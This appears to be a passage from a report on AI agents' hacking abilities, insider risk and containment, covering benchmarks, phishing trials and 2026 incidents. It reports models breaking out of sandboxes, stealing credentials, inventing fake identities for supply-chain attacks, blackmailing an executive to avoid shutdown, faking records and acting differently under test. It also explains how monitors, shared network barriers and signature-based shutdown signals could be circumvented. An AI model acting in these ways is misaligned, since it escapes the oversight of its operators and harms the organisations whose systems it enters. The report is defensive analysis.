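Some testers reported weak cryptography. One professional listed servers that still accepted outdated encryption methods, and an agent called CyAgent reported something similar. The study rated these findings low or medium in severity but rated the default passwords on the Dell controllers critical.

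Although the scoring rewarded difficulty, it gave testers no more reason than a real intruder would have to spend hours on the cryptography. Each exploited flaw earned points for how hard it was to find, how hard it was to exploit and how severe it was. Logging in to a Dell controller with a default password earned 3 + 3 + 8 = 14 points. Exploiting the outdated encryption was much harder but would have earned only 2 + 8 + 2 = 12. A tester who only confirmed that the encryption weakness existed lost a fifth of the exploitation points instead of gaining them, which left 2 − 1.6 + 2 = 2.4.

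In one case, obsolete encryption accidentally protected a server from the professionals, who gave up when modern browsers would not connect to its old Dell controller. ARTEMIS got in with a command-line program that could ignore the problem.

ARTEMIS also missed flaws that people found. When the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four of them, it found each one at least once, which suggests that it had more trouble noticing the flaws than exploiting them. One was a mail server that would send a properly signed email for anyone who asked. A phisher could use it to get a valid signature without stealing the key or breaking the algorithm.

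The rules barred phishing, so the study can't compare attacks on software with attacks on people. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. And the models are now old. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing about sixfold a year. ARTEMIS is therefore better evidence of the weaknesses in a real network than of what agents in late 2026 could do with them.

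### Writing exploits

An attack through a software flaw has two parts, finding the flaw and writing an exploit that uses it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on both in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, which mostly measure exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on this index, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months.

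The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May 2026, 21 major organisations published 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 average. Many were using Mythos Preview to check their software, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for this work. So older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for the search. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that other AI tools had already checked.

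An AI that can't discover new vulnerabilities still benefits from writing better exploits, because organisations take weeks to repair published ones. GPT-6 Astra later achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests this skill on flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome. SecurityWeek reports that the model also found two zero-days on its own in a separate test.

One of Epoch AI's benchmarks shows that sound cryptography can matter little when the software around it is faulty. It contains 405 programs that held money on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network and were exploited by thieves between 2020 and 2025. Ethereum accepts only correctly signed transactions, but a thief can sign a transaction with his own key and exploit an error in the program to make it send him someone else's money. In simulation, Mythos Preview exploited every vulnerability tested.

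### What benchmarks count as cryptography

Many hacking benchmarks do include cryptography, but they rarely publish separate scores for it. UK AISI has 95 short tasks covering cryptography, web exploitation, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and other skills. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the average pass rates at the expert level:

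| Model | Expert tasks passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

These averages provide almost no information about performance on cryptography alone. If a fifth of the tasks were cryptographic, for example, GPT-5.5 could have averaged 71.4% by failing all of them and passing 89% of the others, or by passing all of them and 64% of the others. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, has the same problem, because three of its five sets of tasks mix cryptography with web attacks and software exploitation.

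The gap must be small for the best models, because they now solve nearly everything in some of the older sets. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, many of them cryptographic. In a 2025 comparison by Lin and colleagues, the best model solved 55%. By June 2026, Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview had essentially reached the maximum score, which it couldn't have done if it were bad at the cryptographic tasks.

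However, solving such a task rarely means breaking a sound algorithm. Whoever sets a puzzle has to make sure that it has a solution, so the setter usually takes a sound algorithm and adds a mistake. One common mistake is to make two RSA keys that share a prime. The number 3,233 from the earlier example is 53 × 61. Suppose a second key uses 3,551, which is 53 × 67. Nobody needs to factor either number, because a method known since ancient Greece quickly finds the largest number that divides both:

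3,551 − 3,233 = 318

3,233 − 10 × 318 = 53

318 = 6 × 53

The last line leaves no remainder, so the shared prime is 53. Dividing each key by 53 gives the other primes. A computer can do the same with two 2,048-bit keys in a fraction of a second, although factoring either one separately would be infeasible. The fault lies in how the keys were generated, and their owners can fix it by making new ones.

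High scores on such tasks are therefore evidence that an AI could bypass cryptography by exploiting faulty implementations. Such an AI might have found a flaw like Zerologon. The scores are much weaker evidence that it could find a new weakness in a sound algorithm, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did in 2026, because tasks with known answers can't test for that.

### Phishing emails and phone calls

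Experiments on people are harder to run because researchers must deceive the participants without harming them. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent emails to 101 volunteers, mostly from universities. The volunteers gave their affiliation and field of work, and expected to receive targeted marketing. The researchers' AI tool searched the web for information about each person, then wrote a profile and a personalized email. It found accurate and useful information in 88% of cases.

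| Type of email | People who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email (control) | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

Each group had only about 25 people, so the true click rate for the AI's emails could plausibly be from 35% to 72%. The results show that these emails worked better than the control email, but not that AI was exactly as good as the experts. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, offering a research collaboration, while the AI wrote a different one for each person. An expert with time to research every target might have done better. On the other hand, the main models in the trial were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far behind 2026 models.

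In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen later tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers, and about 11% fell for them. The emails and the recruitment differed from those in the first trial, so the lower rate doesn't mean that older people are harder to fool.

In a phone call, an AI can answer a suspicious person's questions immediately. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo et al., 2024) tested this with a system that held spoken conversations with 240 participants. The system persuaded many of them to reveal sensitive information, including some who had been explicitly warned about such calls. This is closer to the freight company's phone call than the email trials are, because the caller obtained sensitive information and not just a click. Voice trials also matter because Mandiant's investigators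 now trace more break-ins to phone calls than to phishing emails.

### From a click to a credential

In Heiding and colleagues' first trial, the link led to a survey, so someone who clicked had not typed a password and might have become suspicious if a page had asked for one. An intruder who obtains a password may still have to get past a second login check.

Suppose 54% of recipients click, 30% of those enter their password, and the intruder can use 40% of the passwords. Each email then produces a usable credential with probability

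0.54 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 6.5%.

This is about an eighth of the click rate, but an intruder that emails 20 employees has a 74% chance of obtaining at least one usable credential if they act independently. If each employee also has a 10% chance of reporting the email, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 12%. The intruder will probably get in, and the company will probably find out about the emails.

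A criminal gang might accept this tradeoff, but a misaligned AI that needs to stay hidden might prefer to write to one carefully chosen person, or to use a password it found in a file, since using the password involves nobody who could report it.

Phishing emails may also have to get past another AI before they reach a person. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to classify 381 emails. It caught 97% of the 363 phishing emails and flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. With only 18 legitimate emails, however, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 15%, and an office would soon turn off a filter that blocked that much genuine mail.

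### What agents do when they have a choice

The experiments so far measure what an agent can do when told to attack, though a few recent tests measure whether an agent will use an improper route while doing other work.

Anthropic ran its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports the results:

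| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 improved greatly on Mythos 5, but the problem still occurred in 3.1% of such scenarios. Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real work harder to predict.

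OpenAI used a more ordinary setting, a simulation of 54,218 internal programming tasks. According to Socket, the company's monitoring flagged more serious misbehaviour, including stealing credentials, 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate was about one flag per 1,600 tasks. This is far lower than the rate in Anthropic's test, presumably because the model rarely comes across a credential worth stealing in ordinary programming tasks, though the two companies also counted different things.

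GPT-6 Astra misbehaved much more often when the setting invited deception. UK AISI tested it in simulations of open-source projects, modelled on the kind of attack Mythos 5 had attempted in July. The model tried to insert malicious code in 29.2% of them and invented fake identities to do so (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). This measures the model's willingness to deceive people, but not how many real maintainers would have believed it.

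## Insiders and the access that AI agents are given

An AI agent that already has credentials inside an organisation is in much the same position as an employee. Companies have long dealt with employees who misuse their access, so human insiders are a useful comparison.

### A coding agent at the freight company

Suppose the freight company uses an AI agent to maintain its payment software. The agent has a token that lets it read and change the company's repository, the shared store where programmers keep their code. It can also start the build system, which turns the code into a working program, tests it, signs it and installs it on the payment server. These are ordinary permissions for the job, but a misaligned agent could do a lot with them:

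| What the agent may do | What it can reach that way |
|---|---|
| Read the repository | All the code and its history, including passwords that someone deleted from the current version years ago |
| Run code on the build system | The credentials that the system uses to fetch packages, open test databases and install programs |
| Submit code for building | The company's valid signature on a program that the agent wrote |
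| Change the payment program | The payment records, which the program decrypts in order to process them |
| Edit shared tools and instructions | Colleagues' computers, and other AI agents that follow the instructions |

None of this requires the agent to defeat a protection. Even if the company keeps its signing key in hardware that never releases it, the build system will sign the agent's program because it is designed to sign programs. The signature proves where the program came from, but not that anyone at the company intended what the program does. Switching to a post-quantum signature algorithm would make no difference.

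Insiders can often gain more access without exploiting a vulnerability. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that 83% of the privilege escalation incidents in Verizon's data involved no exploited vulnerability. CIS has an interest in this finding because it publishes guides to secure settings, but the figure is consistent with what Mandiant's investigators saw.

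A careful company would have a programmer review each change before the build. Suppose the reviewer notices 90% of deliberate flaws. If every discovery ended the agent's work there, it would get a flaw through before being caught only 10% of the time. But programmers make honest mistakes every day, and reviewers normally just send the code back. If only one discovery in ten makes anyone suspect the agent, the earlier formula gives

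*S* = *p*/(*p* + *qd*) = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 53%.

An outsider who tries a hundred passwords has no such excuse.

### How often employees misuse their access

Verizon's *2026 DBIR* found that people inside the organisation were involved in 12% of breaches, down from 18% a year earlier. The share ranged by industry from 5% in manufacturing to 22% in education. Most of these insiders had made a mistake, such as sending data to the wrong person. Deliberate misuse of access accounted for 766 breaches, or about 3.4% of the total.

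Even deliberate misuse was most often for convenience. Verizon lists convenience as a motive in 60% of these cases, money in 33%, and espionage and grudges in 4% each. In a typical convenience case, an employee emails company data to a personal account to work from home.

AI agents have so far behaved more like this employee than like a thief. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes break-ins by the company's models partly to a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". If that remains the usual motive, the most likely AI insider is an agent that takes a credential it wasn't given because it is stuck on its task.

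The low share of insider breaches doesn't mean that misusing access is difficult. There are far more people outside any company than inside it, and most employees never try. Insiders are also hard to catch because they use access they legitimately have. Verizon says that reviewing the recent activity of departing staff exposed many breaches that might otherwise have gone unnoticed, so companies that don't do these reviews have presumably missed some.

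### False names, bribes and blackmail

North Korea places IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under stolen or invented identities, largely to earn money for the state. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports a median of 122 days before these workers were detected, the same as for spies, compared with 14 days across all of Mandiant's cases. The 122-day median covers only workers who were eventually caught, so the true median may be longer.

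These workers are probably the closest human equivalent of an AI that hides its goals. Many of them do the job they were hired for, and their good work gives employers little reason to investigate them. A misaligned agent that wrote excellent code for months would benefit in the same way.

Other insiders are recruited after they start work. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas customer support staff to copy customers' data. The breach affected about 69,000 people. The criminals wanted names, contact details and account information so that they could pose as Coinbase and persuade customers to send them cryptocurrency. They didn't need customers' private keys, which the staff couldn't access, because a deceived customer would sign a valid transaction for them.

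Blackmail requires something to threaten people with. NetClean, which sells software that detects abusive material on work computers, told Verizon that about 1 in 500 employees had opened highly compromising material on a work device. Its data covered almost 270,000 computers, which suggests that roughly 540 people had done so. An agent with access to staff mail or browsing records might easily find such material.

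Some models have used private information they found to blackmail people, at least in simulation. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment *Agentic Misalignment*, models that read a fictional company's email learned that the executive who planned to shut them down was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so the rate is weak evidence of how models would behave in ordinary office work.

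### Where the comparison fails

Human insiders differ from one another, but thousands of AI agents may run on the same model. Suppose one programmer in 10,000 would steal from an employer. A thousand companies with 100 programmers each would have about ten thieves, mostly at different companies. If all those companies replaced their programmers with one model, a comparable fault could be present at every company at once, or at none. But copies of a model don't always act alike. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 21% of its runs in the UK test, so a shared fault might appear only occasionally at each company.

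An agent can also be much easier to recruit than a person. The Coinbase criminals had to find employees willing to take money and risk prison, while the thief who attacked an AI company's testing system, described earlier, only had to get the software to read malicious instructions. A well-behaved agent could be following an attacker's instructions within hours, and it might not detect the change.

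The 122-day figure doesn't apply to AI agents either. A person working office hours needs months to explore a large network, while OpenAI's agents went from a first foothold at Hugging Face to administrative access in under 13 hours. An employer that expects to take a few months to catch a dishonest programmer would be far too slow to stop a dishonest agent.

In other respects an employer has more control over an agent than over a person. It can record every command and test the agent thousands of times before giving it any access. It can also replay a suspicious episode with one detail changed, as Järviniemi and colleagues did with Mythos 5, which is impossible with a person. The advantage shrinks if the agent behaves better when it suspects a test, or if it fakes its records, as some of OpenAI's agents did.

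### How much access agents have

Good measurements of agents' permissions are scarce, and most come from companies that sell products for managing permissions. CyberArk, one such company, surveyed security managers in 2025 and reported 82 machine identities (accounts or keys used by programs) for every human one. The managers said 42% of these machine identities had privileged or sensitive access. Both figures are the managers' estimates, whereas Palo Alto Networks counted excess permissions in real cloud accounts. Neither company's figures separate AI agents from ordinary programs.

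Verizon expects agents to rely on machine accounts of this kind. It also found that 37% of organisations had at least one cloud administrator account with multi-factor authentication switched off. An agent that came across the password to such an account could log in with the password alone.

Employees give some AI tools access that their employers never approved. Verizon reports that 45% of employees regularly use AI on work devices, up from 15% a year earlier, and that 67% of users reach AI services through accounts their employer doesn't control. At the average company, more than 15% of users had installed unauthorised AI browser extensions, which often collect what the user is reading. Source code was by far the most common kind of data employees sent to outside AI services against policy. A chatbot can't do much by itself with a file it receives, but an extension that can act in a logged-in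 browser has the employee's access.

A tool that many companies connect to their systems is also a valuable target. In 2025 attackers stole the access tokens that customers had given to Salesloft Drift, a plugin for the sales database Salesforce, and used them to copy those customers' data. Mandiant saw attackers do this more widely, stealing keys from software suppliers and using them to enter customers' systems. A misaligned agent running inside such a supplier would already have the tokens.

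Agents can also find credentials in public. In 2019, the academic researchers Meli, McNiece and Reaves reported finding a few easily recognised kinds of key in more than 100,000 public GitHub repositories, with thousands of new leaks a day. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaks, searched for many more kinds and counted 23.8 million newly leaked secrets on public GitHub in 2024, 25% more than the year before. It also reported that 70% of the secrets it had found leaking in 2022 still worked. Many leaked keys open nothing important, but an agent can try them with little effort, as OpenAI's agents did with the Hugging Face credentials they found in a public dataset.

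### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

AI laboratories have an unusual insider problem because the agent's own weights may be worth stealing. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways attackers might steal a model's weights. It included a method only if it found evidence that attackers had used it or if several experts vouched for it.

| Category | Routes | Example |
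|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a zero-day |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Deceiving an employee |
| Undermining the access controls | 4 | A flaw in encryption or authentication |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Reconstructing a model from its answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps |
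| Physical access | 7 | An armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Suppliers with access to information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes |

Only two of the 38 could plausibly involve cryptanalysis: a flaw in encryption or authentication, and a deliberate backdoor in an algorithm, protocol or product. Both also cover faulty code and sabotage, which this report counts as bypassing cryptography. The list also includes password cracking, but that usually succeeds because the password is weak.

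The figure of two in 38 counts methods, so it depends on how finely RAND divided them. For example, RAND counted an armed break-in and a military takeover separately. The list also predates AI's cryptographic discoveries. RAND's experts warned that most of the attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public.

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) adapted RAND's list to the theft of research ideas, such as a better training method. Their 44 routes don't mention encryption. The omission is weaker evidence than it looks, because they left out routes from the 2024 list that needed no change for the new purpose, and they assume that a company also protects its weights.

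RAND's experts judged several attack routes feasible even for an amateur with a few days and $1,000, including exposed credentials, misconfigurations, deception and former employees. RAND's scale puts a disloyal insider in the same class as ten professional hackers who start outside the organization and spend several months and up to $1 million, because defending against either takes a comparable investment.

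A research agent inside a laboratory could take ideas much more easily than weights. It needs to read the code and internal documents to do its job, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a brief conversation can pass on an important idea. Most work with a model doesn't require a readable copy of its weights, so a company can keep them behind an interface that only returns answers. The weights of the largest models also take up terabytes, and copying two terabytes at 100 megabits a second would take about 44 hours, which gives the company time to notice.

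### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. A handful of people in a private online chat group were using it the same day, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access. The group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training data. Tom's Hardware traces the Mercor breach to an earlier one at LiteLLM, a software supplier.

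Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment. The Next Web reports that the company had no evidence that its own core systems were affected. CAL-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, says that there were three intruders and that Anthropic had revoked their access by late April. The group reportedly didn't use the model for attacks.

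David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought such a leak was almost inevitable because about 40 companies had access and thousands of their employees could probably use the model. If 2,000 people could use it and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999<sup>2000</sup>, or 86%. The intruders could use the model but apparently did not obtain its weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out.

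In October, researchers at Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). AiSeek's summary, *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), lists meeting notes, job offers and staff messages among the data the agent reached, but not source code or model weights. Anthropic said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day.

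## What the evidence implies for containment

Most of the footholds that AI agents gained in 2026 have known remedies, none of which is a new cryptographic algorithm. But some of these remedies depend on public-key cryptography, so a practical way to forge signatures would weaken several of them at once.

### A measure for each foothold

| Foothold | Measure that closes it | Incident it would have interrupted |
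|---|---|---|
| An internet path | Block every route out, including indirect ones through shared services | Claude's break-ins at real companies during Anthropic's tests |
| A credential that one agent passes to others | Separate credentials that soon expire | Agents reusing Hugging Face credentials from their message board |
| More access than the task needs | Least privilege | OpenAI's agents writing messages in a service from which they only had to download software |
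| Passwords and keys left in public | Search for exposed secrets and cancel them | Agents using 14 Hugging Face credentials from a public dataset |
| A published vulnerability | Fast patching | Agents taking over an OpenAI machine on 19 July |
| A guessed password or a deceived employee | Phishing-resistant login | One attacker's break-ins at 600 firewalls |
| Malicious code from outside | Human review before anyone accepts it | Mythos 5's attack on an open-source project, which a maintainer did stop |
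| A signing key that software can read | Hardware that signs without releasing the key | Agents using a stolen key on 19 July |
| A zero-day | Limits on what the affected service can reach, and live monitoring with rapid shutdown | The attacks through OpenAI's package service |

With phishing-resistant login, a physical key or a phone usually signs a request from the genuine website, so the freight company's bookkeeper would have had no code to read out to a caller. None of the agents' known break-ins began with a deceived employee, so the evidence for this measure comes from attacks by humans.

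If a signing key is kept in hardware, an intruder who controls a connected server can still request signatures but can't copy the key for later use. At OpenAI, different agents found a copy of the stolen key six days after the theft and used it to become administrators again.

Closing one foothold may only delay an agent. After OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July, three early attempts to reach the internet through it failed, but agents got out by another route less than two days after the service came back online.

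Measures that block many routes at once are a good place to start. Without an internet connection, agents could not have used the Hugging Face credentials, published a package on PyPI or written to a maintainer, whatever weaknesses those targets had. Restricting credentials is a good next step because it also limits an agent that attacks the network it runs on. Patching closes one vulnerability at a time, and organisations typically take weeks to do it.

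The freight company's coding agent might need outside services for its work, so the company may not be able to disconnect it. The company could still let the agent contact only a short list of addresses, give it a credential that expires after each task, and require a person to approve its code before the build system signs it.

### What the organisations changed

In July, OpenAI first responded by blocking all outgoing traffic from the affected research environment and removing the package service. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out more permanent rules. Code written by a model has to run in a more strongly isolated sandbox, and compromising a single program or service should not be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI also cut back standing privileges, which are access rights that an account holds even when it is not using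 them.

According to the company's technical report on the July incident, high-risk work is also not allowed even an indirect internet connection, although it may use a service that supplies stored web pages. Two separate sets of network controls enforce this, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster of machines, and programs inside can't change either set. The restriction is a response to the agents' use of stolen credentials on 19 July to create new entry points from the internet into OpenAI's cloud systems.

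OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors examine a model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a top-severity alert is a false alarm, they should pause the work. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers. OpenAI estimates this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face, but that estimate benefits from hindsight because OpenAI improved its detection after studying the attack.

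An escape in September tested the new arrangements. A research model in a restricted environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models.

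In October, OpenAI ended internet access for frontier models during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). It also had its strongest models attack the new environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists the kinds of weakness the models found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. Finding these in testing is better than having a misaligned model find them, but the list also suggests that an environment can look sealed when it isn't.

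On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage from training to public release. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts models' output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If that system goes down, the models' output also stops. In September, by contrast, a failed shutdown had left the model running.

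The 35 seconds are a small part of the response time. In September, the alert took 15 minutes and the acknowledgement another three, so a working halt would have stopped the model in less than 19 minutes instead of about 168. That is much less than the 13 hours agents needed to spread through Hugging Face, but long enough to send out a password or a research idea. A faster halt also wouldn't have helped on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff investigated an alert and let the test continue.

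Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found transcripts suggesting that Claude had reached the internet. It concluded that checking every internet path before the tests and watching the logs live would have revealed the problem sooner. It promised more continuous monitoring and stricter checks on the companies that supply its tests. In October it also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions.

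UK AISI is adding detailed controls to its simulated networks so that agents can reach only some of the internet. Its staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be the default in these tests. The institute is also introducing monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and is checking that each task has a legitimate solution.

Disconnecting agents from the internet makes tests less realistic, and Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of that tradeoff. Disconnecting agents during tests also doesn't help contain those that customers connect to the internet themselves.

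### Two layers with a shared weakness

Suppose that an agent has to get past two barriers, a sandbox and a firewall around the whole cluster, and that each fails against 5% of agents. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail against

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

of agents, or one in 400.

Now suppose that both barriers trust the same package service. Four percent of agents can take over this service, which gets them past both barriers. Of the remaining agents, 1.04% can get past each barrier in some other way, so each barrier still fails against 5% of agents overall. But both fail against

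0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0104² ≈ 4.01%

of agents, or one in 25. This is 16 times as many as before, and an engineer who tested the barriers one at a time would measure a 5% failure rate in either design. A third barrier that trusted the same service would barely improve the result. Fixing or removing the service would help much more.

Agents used OpenAI's package service to get around the network controls. So OpenAI now wants several independent controls for each security goal, and is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that its sandboxes share.

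Even independent barriers can fail when many agents try to get past them. If 1,200 agents each have a one-in-400 chance of getting past both barriers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9975<sup>1200</sup>, or 95%. A third independent barrier would reduce it to 14%. The real agents also shared what they learned, so after one succeeded, hundreds more could soon do the same.

A second barrier helps most if it reports the attempts it stops. Suppose agents that have passed the first barrier try the second in turn, 5% of attempts succeed, and the barrier reports a tenth of the failures. In the earlier formula for success before detection, *p* is 0.05 and *d* is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, so an agent gets out before the first alert 34% of the time. If the barrier reports half the failures, this falls to under 10%. The calculation assumes that the first alert ends the test, but OpenAI's early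 alerts did not end its test.

### Protections that depend on signatures

Some containment measures work only because nobody can forge a digital signature:

| Protection | What the signature proves | What a forger could do |
|---|---|---|
| Login tokens | The login service issued the token | Log in as any user, including an administrator |
| Signed software | The code came from an approved source | Install its own program on machines that trust the signature |
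| Encrypted links | The computer at the other end is the right one | Pose as that computer, if it can intercept the connection |
| Hardware attestation | A machine is running approved software | Pass off a machine it controls as an approved one |

In hardware attestation, a chip in a computer signs a record of the software the computer has started. Other systems can check this record before sending the computer secrets, such as the key to a model's encrypted weights. A forged record could cause them to send the key to a machine that an agent controls.

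Forging credentials could help an agent even without an internet connection. OpenAI's package service accepted administrator tokens signed with RSA. If an agent inside the network had computed the private key from the public one, it could have become an administrator without stealing the key or finding a zero-day. It would still have needed enough computing power, which is easier to limit in a sandbox than on the open internet.

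Shutdown systems could have the same weakness. A system designed to stop a model when the controller fails needs a regular signal that the controller is still working. If that signal were a message authenticated by a vulnerable signature, an agent might forge it and keep running. Designers could avoid this by authenticating the message with a symmetric key that the agent can't access.

Some containment measures don't depend on public-key cryptography, such as a firewall that drops all outgoing traffic or a machine with no network cable. An agent also can't misuse a credential that nobody gave it, unless it can forge one. But administrators often change firewall settings over a network, and the login that protects those settings may rely on digital signatures.

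### The timetable for new cryptography

The US government was already speeding up its move to post-quantum cryptography before the December findings. An executive order of 22 June 2026 moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. Two days later the White House budget office sent agencies instructions for carrying it out, in Vought's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). The main dates, including those for national security systems in Wiley Connect's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, are:

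| Deadline or target | Who has to move |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | Some US national security systems that use certain approved products |
| 1 January 2027 | All new purchases for US national security systems |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI, with critical systems earlier |
| 2029 | Google |
| 2030 | US federal agencies |
| 2035 | All US national security systems, under the policy before the June order |

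The NSA's December advisory describes steps organisations can take before they replace anything. Otto reports that the advisory tells them to list where they use public-key algorithms, modernise the systems that issue certificates and decide what to do about equipment they can't update. It also tells them to move web services to TLS 1.3, a newer version of the standard for encrypted connections, and use approved settings.

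Organisations may eventually have to replace the new quantum-resistant algorithms too. In conference slides from March, Stern (2026) expected no major revisions to the NSA's list of these algorithms during the transition. AI has since produced new attacks on structured lattices, although they don't threaten the key sizes people use. Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, a cryptography company, told Otto that the priority is "crypto-agility", or knowing where an organisation uses cryptography and being able to replace it without disrupting the business. This advice is sound whichever algorithm fails next, although Keyfactor stands to gain from it.

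### Would new cryptography have stopped an agent?

Moving to post-quantum cryptography would not have stopped any of the agents' known break-ins in 2026, because none of them depended on breaking an algorithm. For example, OpenAI's package service accepted a forged token with an invalid signature, and a stronger signature algorithm would not have changed that. The same is true of two other incidents that TechSpot reports. OpenAI's agents used developer keys they found online to access US Census Bureau data, and an internal model published a researcher's GitHub token while trying to cheat on a task.

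The move may still be urgent because foreign actors may be collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later, as the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) notes in its summary of the June order. Suppose that the freight company's contracts must stay secret for ten years and that replacing its encryption takes three years. The last contract it sends under the old encryption must then stay secret until year 13. If someone learns to break that encryption in year 12, every recorded contract from the third year of the migration is exposed while it must still be secret. Faster migration would protect some of those contracts, but the company can't protect copies that an eavesdropper already has.

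Signatures are different, because a forged login works only if a server still trusts the old key when the intruder presents it. The company has until forgery becomes affordable to make its servers stop trusting the old keys. But it may not know when that happens, and a machine it buys today could keep trusting the same keys for many years. Anthropic and OpenAI have kept the details of their findings secret, so most organisations can't calculate how much time they have.

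Engineers who replace cryptography in a hurry will write new code and change many settings, and both can introduce the kinds of vulnerabilities and misconfigurations that agents have actually exploited.

### Which work should come first?

UK AISI describes standard security practice as the most effective response and says it matters more as AI advances. It advises organisations to be careful with external code and to require basic security standards from their suppliers. It also points to a joint call for action by the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies (US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly calls for fixing insecure software and weak access controls, which have persisted for decades.

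The breach statistics and most of the agents' methods support this view. A company that leaves a management page open to the internet with a weak password won't gain much from a better signature algorithm. But decades of advice about basic precautions have not produced well-maintained networks, and several of the attacks in UK AISI's own incident nearly succeeded. Basic precautions also can't fix a vulnerability that nobody knows about.

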